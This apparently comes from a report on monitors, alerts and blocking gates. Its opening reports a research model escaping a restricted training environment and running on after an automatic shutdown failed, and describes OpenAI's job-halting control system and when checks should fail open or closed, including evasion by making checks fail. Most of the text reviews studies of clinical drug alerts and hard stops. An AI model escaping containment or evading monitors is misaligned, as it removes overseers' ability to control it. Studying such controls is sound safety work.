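TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes of a research model getting out of a restricted training environment, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Nearly 90% of the delay came after a person had seen the alert, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

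In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. A cache in the permission check causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop.

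If the September alert had triggered a halt this fast, the run would have ended in about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to stop the job. OpenAI no longer requires a human decision for at least one kind of alarm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November 18 safety account, says work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

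### When the check itself fails

When a check crashes or takes too long to return a verdict, it either lets the action through (failing open) or refuses it (failing closed).

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that Azure's filter fails open, meaning that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, with an error message in a separate field indicating that the filter didn't run. An application that checks only the success code will treat the unfiltered text like any other answer. Microsoft advises customers to check for the error message, and a customer can in effect make the filter fail closed by withholding every answer that carries it.

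Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, it refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns, as 凤凰网 reports. Azure may differ because a filter that failed closed could take down its customers' products, whereas a false stop at OpenAI delays the company's own research.

The last section's cutoff for blocking, F ÷ (F + L), can also be used to choose between failing open and refusing. Without a verdict, the base rate is the best estimate of the probability that an action is bad. In the worked example, the base rate is 0.1% and the cutoff is about 2%, so failing open has the lower expected loss. Refusing would make sense only if a bad action caused at least 1,000 times the loss of a wrongful block, or about four working weeks of repair.

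The answer can differ for risky actions. In the selective check above, about 1.3% of the actions in the risky group are dangerous, which is not far below the cutoff. Doubling the repair cost would lower the cutoff to about 1% and make refusal the better choice. A pipeline could therefore fail open for edits inside a project and closed for commands that delete live data.

Two things complicate this calculation. Wrongful blocks can do more harm during a long outage. A brief failure may require only one retry, but a gate that refuses everything for a day stops all work. The base rate may also underestimate how often bad actions coincide with a failed check, because anyone who wants a bad action to get through has a reason to make the check fail. This is a reason to fail closed wherever the monitor has to guard against deliberate evasion as well as accidents.

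Suppose 1% of checks run past the time limit, or 4 of the 400 in the example. If the gate fails closed, it wrongly blocks about 4 more actions per session, doubling the number of wrongful blocks. If it fails open, its effective recall falls from 90% to about 89%, provided that checks on dangerous actions time out no more often than others. They may well time out more often, because complicated commands take longer to judge, and recall would then fall further. A longer limit reduces both problems but makes the user wait longer in the slowest cases.

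Besides letting an action through or refusing it, the pipeline can retry the check, send the action to a person, or hold it until the monitor is working again. Asking a person suits rare failures, but in a long outage it would bring back all the approval prompts the monitor had replaced.

An advisory monitor fails open because the action doesn't depend on its verdict. If the monitor crashes, no warnings appear and the user may assume everything is fine, so the display needs to distinguish "no problems found" from "check did not run".

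## What clinicians do with advisory alerts

Clinicians override most of the drug-safety alerts they see. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) gives the best-known estimate, 49% to 96%, from a review of 17 papers. An override here means that the clinician neither cancelled nor changed the order after an alert appeared. The rate for serious overdose alerts fell below this range at one hospital, where clinicians overrode only 27% of them, compared with 53% of alerts about milder overdoses. Override rates can also rise over time. At a Boston hospital, the rate for allergy alerts went from about 50% to 75% in five years.

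More recent override rates are no lower. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software there generated an average of 3.23 alerts for each drug ordered for inpatients.

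In the studies van der Sijs reviewed, clinicians overrode alerts mainly because so many were trivial, irrelevant or repeated. In one survey, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them. Van der Sijs began this research after doctors at a Rotterdam hospital complained about useless alerts and said they often confirmed orders without reading the warning.

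A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are making mistakes. A perfect clinician would act on every correct alert and override every false one, so their override rate would be one minus the monitor's precision. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) examined 382 alerts of 20 frequently overridden types and judged only 7.3% of them clinically relevant. A perfect clinician would have overridden about 93% of those alerts, but so would a clinician who dismissed 93% of them at random and therefore acted on only about 7% of the relevant ones. Overriding can also become a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) points out.

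### When an override is the right decision

A doctor can be right to override a correct alert. For example, verapamil and digoxin are heart drugs that can do serious harm together if nobody monitors the patient's digoxin level. If a patient needs both, the doctor may override the alert and order the blood tests. An override can also be right because the patient has already taken the combination safely, the recorded allergy is wrong, or every alternative is worse. Following an alert can be a mistake if the doctor cancels a drug that the patient needs.

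To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers usually take a sample and have pharmacists or doctors read the patients' charts. The reviewers apply written criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

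The type of alert explains part of this range. In one outpatient study, reviewers judged 92% of allergy-alert overrides appropriate, but only 12% of drug-interaction overrides. The sample and the criteria matter too. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), which covered outpatient care over the same three years, found 68.2% of 496 interaction-alert overrides appropriate, even though it sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Reviewers within a study generally agree closely, but this shows only that they apply the criteria consistently, and different criteria might give a different answer.

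Literature reviews can also confuse appropriate overrides with appropriate alerts. Van der Sijs reports that reviewers in a 2003 primary care study agreed with 95.6% of decisions to override valid alerts. Poly and colleagues list an appropriateness rate of 63.5% for the same study, which is probably the share of alerts that were valid, since the other 36.5% were false alarms.

Clinicians' explanations for overriding alerts are weak evidence. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons they give, but Poly and colleagues note that nothing confirms that they monitored the patient. In the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason. Logs can also overstate how often clinicians follow alerts, because some cancel an order after an alert and then enter it again. The 2022 study of 382 alerts therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

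Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. In an intensive care study in Poly and colleagues' review, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Most overrides of either kind cause no harm. In three older studies that van der Sijs reviewed, harm followed between 2.3% and 6% of overridden alerts, and little of it was preventable.

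### Whether alerts improve prescribing

Alerts can improve prescribing even if clinicians override most of them. If clinicians override 900 of 1,000 alerts, they still change 100 orders, and some of those changes may prevent serious errors. Whether those changes justify the other 900 interruptions depends on how much harm they prevent and how long each interruption takes.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, the 2025 review by Bell and colleagues, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies (84%). Of the 13 randomized trials, 8 found a benefit (62%), compared with 50 of the 56 other studies (89%). The other studies may have attributed unrelated changes to alerts. Only 2 of the 13 trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join, a standard protection against bias.

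The review has no randomized evidence for passive alerts. Results also varied with the subject of the alert. Alerts based on laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, while drug-interaction alerts did so in only 5 of 10.

Only 11 of the 69 studies measured patients' health, and 7 of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review of earlier studies, rates the evidence that alerts reduce medication errors as moderate and the evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs as low. It also found that studies of benefits seldom measure drawbacks, such as alert fatigue, so the net benefit is hard to estimate.

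### AI Consult

Conventional alerts follow fixed rules, such as flagging drugs on a list of known interactions. AI Consult, an advisory monitor built by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, uses a language model to check the whole visit. Penda's clinics in and around Nairobi rely on clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and then a supervised internship. These officers treat almost every kind of illness, often without a senior colleague to consult.

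In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the tool sends the clinician's notes, without details that identify the patient, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The instructions sent with the notes cover Kenyan guidelines and Penda's procedures, and give examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

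| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that opens the advice | Nothing, though they can read the advice |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

In this report's terms, a yellow alert is a passive note and a red alert is a soft stop. After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

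OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red blood cells. These are signs of anaemia, which the clinician hadn't included in the diagnosis. AI Consult pointed this out and suggested looking for a cause, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

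Penda's first design showed nothing when the model flagged nothing, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green tick later to show clinicians that the check has run and they can carry on.

#### When the check runs

An early version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. For the next version, Penda tried running the check automatically when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. This was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and it was awkward to take it back.

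The patient had not yet been harmed, but the deadline for persuading the clinician to change the decision was much earlier. Penda therefore moved the check earlier. It now runs each time the clinician finishes typing in one important field and moves to another. These fields are the patient's main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications.

This timing works only if clinicians type during the visit. Some were used to writing their notes afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached them to write as they went and to wait for the check before taking the next step.

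The model also had to answer quickly. When Penda's staff watched clinicians use the tool in real visits, they found that answers arrived late, partly because so many clinicians were sending requests at once. Engineers rewrote the software and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, judging that fast feedback mattered more than the better performance a slower reasoning model might offer on hard cases.

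#### What counts as red

Penda set the thresholds mainly by changing the examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. The threshold for gaps in the patient's history was harder to set. Early versions raised red alerts for missing details that would have been reasonable to record, but recording them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

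Other false alarms came from a poor fit with local practice. For example, the tool flagged children's notes for lacking a blood pressure reading, which Penda does not routinely take. There was also a software fault: when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the tool checked the next section, even if the clinician was still writing it. The unfinished section then triggered another red alert. Penda found this loop in testing and removed it.

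### The 2025 study of AI Consult

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. For the other clinicians, the tool ran in shadow mode, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have raised. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

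During the main study period, from March 1, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Both reductions were much smaller in the first month. The table gives the percentage reduction in errors, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
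| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the treatment error rate fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The rates are high partly because the definition of error was broad and included leaving out important advice to the patient.

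When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The raters also saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes instead of the care, especially for history-taking, where errors fell most. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

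The median visit also lasted longer with AI Consult (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). At 3.4 extra minutes a visit, preventing one treatment error took about 48 minutes of clinicians' time, though the tool also prevented other kinds of error in that time.

### Ignored alerts and coaching

Penda used a "left in red" rate to measure how often clinicians left serious problems unresolved. This is the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was red. If a clinician corrects the problem, the tool checks the notes again and will probably return yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the visit stays red.

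At the start of the study, clinicians who could see the alerts left problems unresolved at about the same rate as clinicians who couldn't, 35–40% in both groups. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that they were generally good, so a noisy monitor alone didn't explain the result.

From March, Penda's managers and respected colleagues at each clinic explained AI Consult and coached clinicians individually. Training sessions covered real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and a comparison with their peers, and many were surprised by how poorly they ranked. By the end of the study, the left-in-red rate had dropped to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult, while it remained at about 40% among those without it.

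Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Penda also made the tool faster and more reliable during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear properly. No group of clinicians received the improved software without coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of the software changes. Clinicians also had more time to get used to the tool.

Part of the improvement apparently came from clinicians learning to avoid some common mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. If clinicians with AI Consult had kept resolving the same proportion of alerts as at the start, their left-in-red rate would have fallen only to about 29%. It fell to 20%, which suggests that they also acted on more of the alerts they received.

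The worked example from the threshold section shows how much such a change can matter. If a wrongful block causes a loss of 10 units and a person stops only 5% of the bad actions the monitor flags, advising causes a loss of about 4.4 units per flag, slightly more than ignoring the monitor. If coaching raises that share to 50%, the loss falls to about 2.6 units with the same monitor and threshold.

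Coaching did not work for everyone. Among the clinicians with the lowest left-in-red rates, the rate fell from about 20% to zero, but among those with the highest, it rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that the second group was generally disengaged. An average can hide a few people on whom the monitor has almost no effect, so a team that relies on advice needs to look at individual rates.

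A low left-in-red rate is useful only if the alerts are right. Red alerts tended to mark worse care. The rating doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits with a diagnosis left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green. For the choice of tests, however, the colour made no clear difference. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Pressure to clear every alert could push clinicians towards worse decisions in cases like this. It would do more damage with the hospital alerts described above, because only 7.3% of them were relevant.

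Two patients died during the study after AI Consult had recommended further checks, and Penda's reviewers thought both deaths were potentially preventable. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult raised several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but this was early in the first month and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain. The tool recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the group without access, where the tool ran in shadow mode and nobody could see its advice.

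### The 2026 randomized trial

The 2025 study found fewer errors but no clear effect on patients. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) was a larger test of patients' outcomes.

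In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors judged the reported events without knowing which group the clinician was in.

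Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted result leans towards AI Consult. They can differ because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics with a larger share of AI Consult patients, the raw comparison would understate the tool's benefit.

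The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the results clearly favoured AI Consult. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the trial found no improvement in several specific decisions, including whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever and whether they referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons involved fewer than 400 patients, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

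#### How clinicians responded to red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues had the panel review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%.

Clinicians fully followed AI Consult's advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The last figure is much lower than the 49–96% override rate for hospital alerts, but the two are hard to compare. Hospital studies usually count any change to the order as a response, whereas AI Consult's advice often had several parts. A clinician who added a missing diagnosis but didn't order the suggested tests would count as partly following it.

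Clinicians rejected 232 of the 1,000 alerts, but the panel considered the advice neutral or worse in only 82, so at least 150 of the rejected alerts contained good advice. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of all cases. Clinicians did not follow the advice at all in only 23.2% of cases, so the panel must also have disapproved of many partial responses.

These ratings don't measure the monitor's precision as defined earlier, because advice can be safe and appropriate even if the original decision would have done no harm, as when an alert prompts for a missing temperature reading. Ignoring such an alert departs from good practice, but the patient may recover just as quickly.

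#### What the null result means

The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and the corresponding odds ratio of about 0.5 is just outside the confidence interval. A smaller benefit remains possible, since their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The error reductions in the 2025 study would probably have produced an effect too small for this trial to detect. If AI Consult prevented 13% of treatment errors, and every treatment failure resulted from such an error, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. A trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect this reduction reliably, given this trial's assumptions about chance and differences between clinicians.

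Errors and failures are less closely linked than that. The panel in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of visits, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and others get worse despite good care. Some errors, such as missed high blood pressure, may take years to cause harm.

Patients' own behaviour can even make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received unsuitable medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only suitable ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they expected. A monitor that stops unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care while leading more patients to try another clinic.

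The trial measured the effect of giving clinicians access to advice, whether or not they followed it. AI Consult ran automatically, but clinicians could ignore it, and the researchers added no incentives or enforcement to encourage its use. The effect might have been larger if clinicians had followed more of the good advice while still rejecting the few unsafe suggestions. The result is a fair estimate of what the tool does under those conditions, but not of what it would achieve with stronger coaching or as a blocking gate.

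Other features of the trial may also have reduced the measured effect. Clinicians in both groups worked at the same clinics and could learn from each other. The trial began only days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult before and may have kept habits learned from it. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback, which left less room for improvement than at a typical clinic.

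The trial found no sign that AI Consult harmed patients. The AI Consult group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the control group had 17, far too few to rule out a rare harm.

The tool is cheap enough that even a small benefit could be worthwhile. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 per patient lower in the AI Consult group. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the large increase in consultation time seen in the 2025 study did not recur. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the software, and of any coaching needed to get clinicians to act on its alerts.

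## What happens when hospital alerts block an order

At Penda's clinics, clinicians could dismiss any alert and often dismissed good ones. To make alerts change more decisions, a hospital can require clinicians to respond before continuing, or it can block the order. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested both designs in randomized trials that began a week apart in August 2006.

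Both trials concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Several common drugs make bleeding more likely when patients take them with warfarin.

### Two trials of warfarin alerts

In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a soft stop on orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to see either a custom alert that required a response or the passive alert that came with the commercial ordering software. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug after the alert.

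Requiring an answer did not measurably help. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of the passive ones. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high when an answer was required, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 2.16. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but the results give no reason to expect one.

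The other trial tested a much stronger alert for orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's medical school and hospital system. Pharmacists at the university's main hospital already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some still prescribed the combination.

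*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the new alert as a "nearly hard stop". A window appeared with a message that the software could not process the order. Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Half of the 1,981 clinicians in the trial got this alert, and the other half continued to get calls from pharmacists.

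| | Anti-inflammatory trial | Antibiotic trial |
|---|---|---|
| Alert tested | Soft stop that required a response | Nearly hard stop that blocked the order |
| Comparison | Passive alert on the screen | Phone call from a pharmacist |
| Desired responses to the tested alert | 114 of 464 (25%) | 111 of 194 (57.2%) |
| Desired responses in the comparison group | 154 of 560 (28%) | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |
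| Adjusted odds ratio for an undesired order | 1.22 (0.69 to 2.16) | 0.12 (0.045 to 0.33) |
| Duration | 16 months | 6 months, after an early stop |

The block clearly changed what clinicians ordered, while the soft stop made no detectable difference. But the trials involved different drugs and comparison groups, so the gap between 25% and 57.2% doesn't measure what blocking adds to a soft stop. Nobody in the antibiotic trial's comparison group saw an on-screen alert.

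The antibiotic trial may also have overstated the block's advantage because of how it counted responses. It counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes of the alert or, in the comparison group, of the moment when the alert would have appeared. If a pharmacist phoned after half an hour and the clinician then cancelled the order, the trial would apparently still have counted a failure. The pharmacists' calls may therefore have worked more often than the recorded 13.5%.

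The sample was also smaller than it looks, because only 55 clinicians in the intervention group triggered the alert and only 45 in the comparison group would have. The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed when the trial ended. Even a block may lose some of its effect as clinicians get used to it.

### The four delays

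The university's ethics board had questioned whether the antibiotic trial was ethical, because it was sure the block would work and worried about patients whose clinicians would not get the block. The board eventually approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended consequences every month.

Those checks found four patients in the intervention group who did not get a drug when they needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not receive the antibiotic to prevent an infection. The other two got their warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The board considered this serious enough to end the trial early, in February 2007.

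Apparently none of the four came to harm. The researchers checked the patients' records and found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine also reported no harm. Strom said in an interview for HealthExec's *AIM Feature* that the intervention "later caused harm", but he seems to have meant the delays themselves. Four good outcomes are weak evidence that such delays are safe, because a patient can go three days without warfarin and avoid harm by luck. Only 52 patients had orders that triggered the block, so the four with delays were one in 13.

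The trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers did not measure how many cases of bleeding it prevented. Strom and Schinnar note that measuring this would have required a further review of patients who received both drugs. In terms of the cost formula, the trial found some harmful wrongful blocks but did not estimate the losses from letting the orders through.

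The trial's main measure could not have revealed the problem either. A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within 10 minutes, even if the clinician had given up on the order and left the patient without warfarin for three days. If any gate's success is measured by how many orders it stops, its wrongful blocks will also count as successes.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. Its instructions for clinicians ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic were to stop the antibiotic, after which the warfarin order would go through. It mentioned calling the pharmacy only for clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic. It gave no instructions for patients already on the antibiotic who needed both drugs, though a call to the pharmacist could still have cleared the order.

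Penn Medicine said in 2010 that about 300 patients a year received both warfarin and the antibiotic at its hospitals, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who have HIV. The built-in exception for *Pneumocystis* cleared only seven alerts during the trial. HealthExec reports that clinicians in the intervention group reordered the blocked drug within 10 minutes 83 times, and 78 of those orders were for warfarin. Warfarin orders were only about three times as common as orders for the antibiotic, which doesn't explain so large a share, so clinicians may have most needed an exception that the alert did not describe. Some of the 78 orders may also have been mistakes that should have been blocked.

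After the trial, the hospitals went back to having pharmacists call clinicians. On a call, the pharmacist can find out why the patient needs both drugs, or suggest an alternative. The call is advisory, because the clinician can still keep the order. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) summarises an editorial in which the physician David Bates called the trial a vivid example of the unintended consequences that had slowed hospitals' adoption of electronic ordering.

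### The wider evidence on hard stops

Most published studies of hard stops report better results than this. In a 2018 review of 32 studies, Powers and colleagues at Yale found improvements in 79% of the studies that measured health outcomes and 88% of those that measured whether clinicians did what the alert was designed to make them do. (TechTarget's news report on the review, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, swaps these two percentages.) Benefits in individual studies included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary back scans.

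Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them directly. The fourth study, of reminders to renew patient restraint orders, found no difference between the two, though both did better than no alert.

These results show that hard stops usually change behaviour, as one would expect when software can refuse an order. Taking an order off the clinician's menu reduced laboratory tests and spending in every study of this design in *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*. The drop in orders doesn't show whether the patients who went without a test needed it.

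The evidence about patients' health is much weaker. The 79% seems to include outcomes such as spending and the number of tests. In TechTarget's account, which reports patients' health separately, 11 of 15 studies found that care delivery improved, but only half of the studies that measured patients' health found that it improved.

The evidence comparing hard stops with soft stops is weaker still. Only one of the four direct comparisons measured a care-delivery outcome, the cost of duplicate laboratory tests, and none compared how often patients were harmed. The review therefore doesn't show whether a hard stop is safer for patients than a soft stop on the same order.

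Eleven of the 32 studies reported unintended effects. The other 21 may have had none, or the researchers may not have looked for them. The Strom trial found its four delays because the ethics board insisted on monthly checks. Without those checks, it might have been published as a clear success, with an odds ratio of 0.12.

The studies also covered very different kinds of hard stops. Some blocked an order with a pop-up window, while others made clinicians fill in part of a form before moving on. A missing form entry usually takes seconds to fix, so an average over all these studies is a poor guide to what happens when a hospital blocks a drug order.

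Alerts that clinicians can dismiss have a mixed record in reducing unnecessary care. A December 2025 review, *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, found favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies of alerts in primary care. These included fewer inappropriate tests, scans and antibiotic prescriptions. Hospitals that have tried dismissible alerts without success have some reason to consider blocking, at least for orders where a mistaken block would do little harm.

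### Duplicate laboratory tests

A doctor may order a blood test without realising that a colleague has already ordered it. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes how Procop and colleagues blocked duplicate orders for more than 1,200 laboratory tests. A clinician who still wanted the test had to phone the laboratory.

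Clinicians phoned to override only 3% of the blocks. The hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, counting materials and laboratory staff's time but not the time doctors spent on the phone. The low override rate probably means most of the duplicates were unnecessary, since the earlier order would often provide the result. But phoning is a nuisance, so some clinicians with a good reason to repeat a test may have given up.

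Horng and colleagues tried a less restrictive design in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. If someone had already ordered a test during the visit, a red highlight appeared around its checkbox. Clinicians saw the highlight before deciding whether to order the test, and they could ignore it.

Over the next year, the number of unintentional duplicate laboratory orders fell from 4,485 to 2,731. After adjusting for how busy the department was and other factors, the researchers estimated a reduction of 49%. Duplicate scans and X-rays fell by 40%, but duplicate drug orders, which were already rare, did not clearly change. The researchers estimated that clinicians spent nearly 17 fewer hours a year cancelling orders.

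We can't tell from this result whether the highlight works as well as a block. Horng and colleagues counted an order as an unintentional duplicate only if someone later cancelled one of the pair, so they missed duplicates that nobody noticed. They also compared one year with the next, without a randomized control group. Still, a team that plans to block an action can first check whether showing information earlier would prevent most of the mistakes.

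### Tests for *Clostridioides difficile*

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often in hospital patients. Up to 15% of healthy adults carry it without being ill, and the most sensitive test can't distinguish a carrier from someone with an infection. If a doctor tests a patient whose diarrhoea comes from a laxative, a positive result may therefore lead to needless treatment.

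Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues (2023), in *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*, studied a hard stop on these tests at five hospitals in Michigan. From the fourth day of a patient's stay, the software blocked the test in any of the following cases:

- The patient had received a laxative or similar drug in the past 48 hours.
- The patient was less than a year old.
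- The patient had tested negative in the past seven days, or positive during the same stay.

The alert gave the reason for the block and a contact for requesting an exception. The medical director of infection prevention, or a deputy, then reviewed the case. Clinicians could also stop the laxative and order the test 48 hours later if the diarrhoea continued.

Test orders fell by 28% and the recorded rate of infection by 58%. The second figure may overstate the fall in illness, because US hospitals count a case whenever a test is positive, whatever caused the diarrhoea. About 45% of the cases that these hospitals recorded as starting in hospital in 2019 were in patients on laxatives or similar drugs. Blocking tests for such patients lowers the recorded rate even if just as many people are ill. The recorded rate also affects how much the US government pays hospitals, which gives them a reason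 to prefer fewer tests. Both figures compare the two years before 2020 with two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when much else in hospitals changed.

The overrides are better evidence that the design was sensible. Reviewers allowed 289 of them, which led to 248 tests. Of these tests, 26 were positive, and the hospitals treated all 26 patients. Without overrides, the block would have delayed or prevented these diagnoses. If all the overrides fell within the two-year study period, there were about 12 a month, few enough for a specialist to consider each one.

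Shallal and colleagues found no reports of harm from delayed testing, and no patients who returned to hospital with an infection missed because of the block. But they did not know how many times the block appeared, so they could not calculate what share of clinicians asked for an exception. It would also be hard to find patients in the data whose clinicians should have asked for an exception but didn't.

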